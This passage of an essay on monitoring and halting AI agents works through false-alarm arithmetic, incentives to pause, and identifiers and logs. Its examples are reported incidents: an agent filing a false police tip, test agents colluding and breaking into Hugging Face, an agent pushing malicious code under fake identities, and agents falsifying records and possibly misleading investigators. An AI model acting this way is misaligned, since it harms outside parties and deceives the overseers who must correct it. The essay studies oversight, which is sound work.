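| Act in time | 0.7 | 38% |

The hospital would prevent only 38% of the harm, even with a perfect log and a monitor that catches 95% of bad actions. Replacing the monitor with a perfect one would raise this to 40%. Letting whoever receives the alarm stop the agent without asking anyone would raise it to 48%, and would require no new technology for observing the agent. Always acting in time would raise it to 55%.

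The hospital has more chances to stop the agent if the harm is repeated. If the agent did the same damage every night and each night's response were independent, staff would have a 77% chance of stopping it by the third night. But failures of this kind tend to persist. If the only manager who can give permission is away for a week, staff will be no more able to stop the agent on the second and third nights than on the first.

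### Too many alarms

Noticing and understanding both get harder as agents do more. Suppose a seller's agents take a million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful, and a monitor flags 95% of the harmful actions and 1% of the innocent ones. It will raise 9 or 10 real alarms a day and about 10,000 false ones. Fewer than 1 alarm in 1,000 is real, even though the monitor classifies 99% of all actions correctly.

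If checking an alarm takes five minutes, checking them all takes more than 830 hours a day, which is full-time work for over a hundred people. A team of five could check 480 a day. They would find a real case about every other day and catch less than 5% of the harmful actions, even though the monitor detects 95% of them.

A second monitor can check what the first one flags. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's, it will pass on about 9 real alarms and 100 false ones, so 1 in 12 is real and two people can check them all. If it tends to misjudge the same innocent actions as the first monitor, it will remove few of the false alarms.

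Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed those and, Anthropic reports, found the four known incidents and nothing else as severe. That is 2.3 million flagged transcripts per incident, far more than people could have read. Finding all four again is some evidence that the method works, but four is a small number, and the search took place after the damage.

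### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model's task was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Anthropic took more than two months to discover what had happened (Mitchell, *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026), and told the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026).

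Two days later, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes this and other cases in which Claude acted on real websites, some run by US government agencies. The company judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

The police had marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm, but they still called the delay unacceptable. For 81 days they had held a tip about a murder without knowing that a machine had made it up. If a detective had believed it, nobody at Anthropic would have been ready to correct the mistake.

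Anthropic was eventually able to identify the model, the date and the task, so it must have had the relevant records, but it took a long time to notice the behaviour. Filling in a form is ordinary for a web agent, and a monitor built to catch break-ins would be unlikely to flag it. Cutting off live internet access was a simple remedy, and Anthropic could have done it as easily in July as in October.

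### Seven weeks of warnings

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to get good scores on the tests. In this case staff noticed early signs of trouble well before the break-in. OpenAI's technical report on the incident and METR's investigation of it give this sequence:

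| Date | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchanged messages and used the internet without permission, and an internal team saw some of this | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to a test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of a shared service | Staff rebuilt the service, and tests resumed on 7 July |
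| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the breach | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alarm led staff to evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

Someone at OpenAI had noticed the agents' behaviour about six weeks before the breach, so the failure came after the behaviour was observed. In early July the leaders in charge of incident response either did not know that the agents had been exchanging messages or did not see why it mattered. On 27 June responders understood enough to connect the alarm with a particular test, but chose to let the test run. On 5 July they intervened, fixed the weakness they knew about and restarted the tests two days later, but the agents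 found others.

OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but the alarm on 27 June had already come two weeks before the breach. An earlier alarm helps only if the people who receive it are more willing to stop the test.

OpenAI also wasn't using a control that it offers its customers, in which another model reviews an agent's riskier commands before they run. After the incident, OpenAI tried this system on records of the agents' actions and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. The company had left its usual safeguards off during the tests to measure everything the models could do.

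Three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI working to understand the records afterwards. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they report that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

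The researchers had around 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. If the average transcript ran to 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 65 years to read them all. The researchers therefore left much of the analysis to AI agents, which wrote well over a thousand pages and were often unreliable. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record, though every case the researchers found was small and easy to spot.

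Even this unusually complete record doesn't explain why most of the agents coordinating the attack stopped at about the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended them, but don't know what it was. OpenAI didn't connect the attack with its own agents until eight days later, so the shutdown was probably luck rather than a decision to intervene.

The investigation also covered only the agents' conduct, not the company's. Greenblatt's (2026) summary lists the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies among the matters out of scope. Readers can therefore compare two accounts of what the agents did, but they have only OpenAI's account of why the June test kept running.

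### An alert that led to action

UK AISI's own incident in the same month shows how quickly an organisation can act once it notices a problem. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

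This activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. The team running the exercise began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, found the malicious code and declared an incident. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. They also disabled internal access to the most capable models.

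UK AISI's staff had an easier decision than OpenAI's on-call staff had in June, because they could see an attack on an outside project rather than just odd activity on an internal network. They acted quickly after the alert, but three days had already passed. The alert came from the institute's general security monitoring, which happened to pick up the data transfer. Nobody had built a monitor for the exercise itself. An agent that had caused the same harm through ordinary-looking traffic might have continued for much longer, and in several cases only outsiders' vigilance prevented damage.

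The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It is now introducing real-time monitoring that can flag or block actions outside the test's scope. It will also require staff to justify internet access each time, and will check that tasks can be solved in the intended way. AISI's 1 October update covers the security changes made so far and the work that remains.

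Anthropic has made a similar change. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This reverses the usual order, because the software acts before people work out what happened. But every false alarm now ends a task. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of a million actions a day, it could interrupt up to 10,000 legitimate tasks a day. That might be tolerable in a test but not in a hospital, where some tasks could be urgent.

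### Who may halt an agent?

Several parties can restrict or stop the hospital's agent, each in a different way. The engineer can cancel its passwords, which protects the hospital's files but leaves the agent running. The seller can switch the model off, but perhaps only for every customer at once. The cloud provider can freeze the account, along with everything else the hospital runs there. Hugging Face could block OpenAI's agents from its own systems, but it could not stop the tests that had produced them. In Kalman's terms, each party's input can affect only some of the quantities that matter, so the hospital should find out before an emergency what each party can control.

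Someone with the authority to act must also be available when an alarm is raised. OpenAI has changed its rules since July. It aims for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and the most serious alarms page someone at any hour. Those who respond may end the experiment themselves. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test automatically if nobody responded, and on tools that would let responders halt every test of a given type at once. It plans to specify who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart.

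The most important of these changes is that the test should now be paused when people are unsure. In June it continued because nobody thought it had to stop. Up to an hour could still pass between the activity and the pause. That would have been soon enough to interrupt a three-day break-in, but not to save a storage volume that an agent can delete in a second. For actions that nobody can undo, the hospital needs a check beforehand or a delay that makes the action reversible.

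Pausing by default makes sense only if enough of the alarms are real. Suppose a pause costs $50,000 and an uninterrupted attack costs $20 million. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance that an alarm is real exceeds 50,000/20,000,000, or 0.25%. Fewer than 0.1% of alarms from the single monitor described earlier are real, so pausing for each one is not worthwhile. After the second monitor has checked them, about 8% are real, and pausing every time is worthwhile. A rule to stop when in doubt therefore needs a good filter for false alarms, or staff will soon learn to ignore it.

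### Reasons not to stop

That calculation counts the whole cost of an attack, whoever pays it. A developer that expects to pay only 1% of the damage, because the rest falls on a company like Hugging Face, will compare the $50,000 pause with a loss of $200,000. It will then pause only if the alarm has at least a 25% chance of being real, so it will ignore alarms that are right 8% of the time. Making developers pay for all the damage would make the two thresholds equal, provided that victims could find out whose agent had harmed them.

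The person on call faces a similar problem. If she pauses the agent, everyone sees the disruption the next morning, and eleven times out of twelve the alarm was false. If she lets it run, most nights nothing happens. Managers who judge her by these outcomes will teach her to wait, even though preventing one attack would justify hundreds of needless pauses. They could avoid this by judging her on what she knew at the time rather than on whether the alarm was false.

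Halting can also be the wrong decision. An agent that stops halfway through moving the hospital's files may leave them in worse condition than if it had finished. The hospital can reduce this risk by requiring agents to work in small steps that leave the files usable after each one. Stopping security tests has a downside for safety too, because the tests produce knowledge that developers need to build safeguards.

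Developers also have a reason not to look too closely, since a company that searches its records may find something embarrassing and have to decide whether to publish it. Platformer, a technology newsletter, points out that OpenAI had no legal obligation to make so much detail public. Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. They say this affected some of their judgements while drafting and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. A legal duty to investigate would ease that pressure, because outsiders would no longer depend on an invitation.

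Another way to weaken these incentives is to make permission expire. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that testing before release can't be the main means of control. Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour review before wide internal use of the model, but the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, during monitored use. The institute wants more emphasis on gradual release, live monitoring, incident handling and recurrent authorisation. If the hospital agent's permission to delete files expired each month unless someone renewed it, an undecided manager would no longer leave a dangerous permission in place by doing nothing.

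### Identifiers and activity logs

People can't ask the right company to stop an agent unless they know whose agent it is. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues define visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. They assess agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to increase visibility. These measures differ in how much they reveal and how intrusive they are.

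An identifier shows the other party that it is dealing with an AI agent, and can also show which agent it is and who is responsible for it. If the false murder tip had carried one, the police could have discarded it on 18 July and called Anthropic the same day. The company's own monitoring would then have mattered much less. An identifier can also give outsiders some control, because a website could refuse identified agents or let them read pages but not submit forms.

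An agent with a reason to pass as a person also has a reason to leave off its identifier. The agent in UK AISI's exercise invented several people, and would hardly have labelled their messages as coming from an AI. Identifiers are therefore more dependable if the company running the agent attaches them to its traffic automatically, in a way the agent can't control. Websites could also give identified agents privileges that unidentified ones lack. Neither measure would do much about a criminal who runs an agent on their own computers. Chan and colleagues also look at what the firms that supply computing power and software services could do about such decentralised uses.

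Activity logs record an agent's inputs and outputs so that people can reconstruct events later. A hospital might log every deletion in full but only count the files an agent reads, which would keep most patients' details out of the log. Chan and colleagues warn that all three measures affect privacy and could concentrate power. A company that stores the complete logs of millions of agents knows a great deal about the people who use them. The hospital could reduce this risk by keeping the logs itself and letting the seller see them only after an incident.

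Of the three measures, only real-time monitoring can interrupt an action as it happens, and only if someone has connected it to a switch.

### What late records are good for

A defender of transparency can reply that records can be worth keeping even if they don't stop an incident. Courts and accident investigators nearly always work after the event, but their work still deters carelessness, teaches people how to avoid future accidents and establishes who was to blame.

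The Hugging Face case is good evidence for the point about blame. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords among files that the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those passwords during its own investigation, which had also turned up the name of one of OpenAI's servers. By comparing records, the two companies could trace an unexplained attack to its source within a day. Without logs on both sides, Hugging Face might never have learned who had attacked it, and OpenAI might have gone on running the tests.

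Records can also help people divide blame more fairly. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, UK AISI's technical report lists five factors that may have contributed to its incident. One was that the institute had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet. Someone who saw only the malicious code would probably have blamed the model alone.

Learning from a logged failure helps most when many customers use the same agent. Suppose ten hospitals run an agent with the same hidden fault, which will destroy some records at each hospital at a different time during the year. If each hospital has a 38% chance of preventing the loss, about six will lose records. If the seller can use the log of the first loss to find the fault and repair it everywhere before a second hospital is affected, only about one will. The log doesn't help that first hospital, and it would help none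 of them if all ten agents failed on the same night.

OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning from past training runs and found that several kinds of misconduct had increased during the training of the model mainly responsible for the attack. In some cases, training had rewarded the model for this misconduct. OpenAI is now expanding its monitoring of training and setting thresholds at which staff must intervene.

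But people can also fail to learn from good records. In May 2026, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all contributed to the report. The three incidents described above all happened within the next three months. The earlier records may have prevented other incidents, which nobody would have heard about, but they didn't lead every organisation to monitor its tests as they ran.

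Deterrence works better on people and companies than on AI agents, and it depends on someone acting on at least some of the records. If a careless seller saves $1 million by skimping on safety and has a 5% chance of being penalized, the penalty must exceed $20 million to make carelessness unprofitable on average. Complete logs might raise the chance of detection to 50%, in which case a penalty of just over $2 million would be enough. With no penalty, even certain detection would deter the seller only through embarrassment.

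Logs of agents' actions also leave out the human decisions that investigators need to understand. OpenAI's timeline includes the advice that the test could continue on 27 June, but not the reasons for it. The staff may have misread the alarm, lacked the authority to stop the test, or thought that stopping it would cost too much, and each of these problems has a different remedy. The hospital should record its staff's decisions alongside the agent's actions, including who received each alarm, what they knew and why they let the agent carry on.
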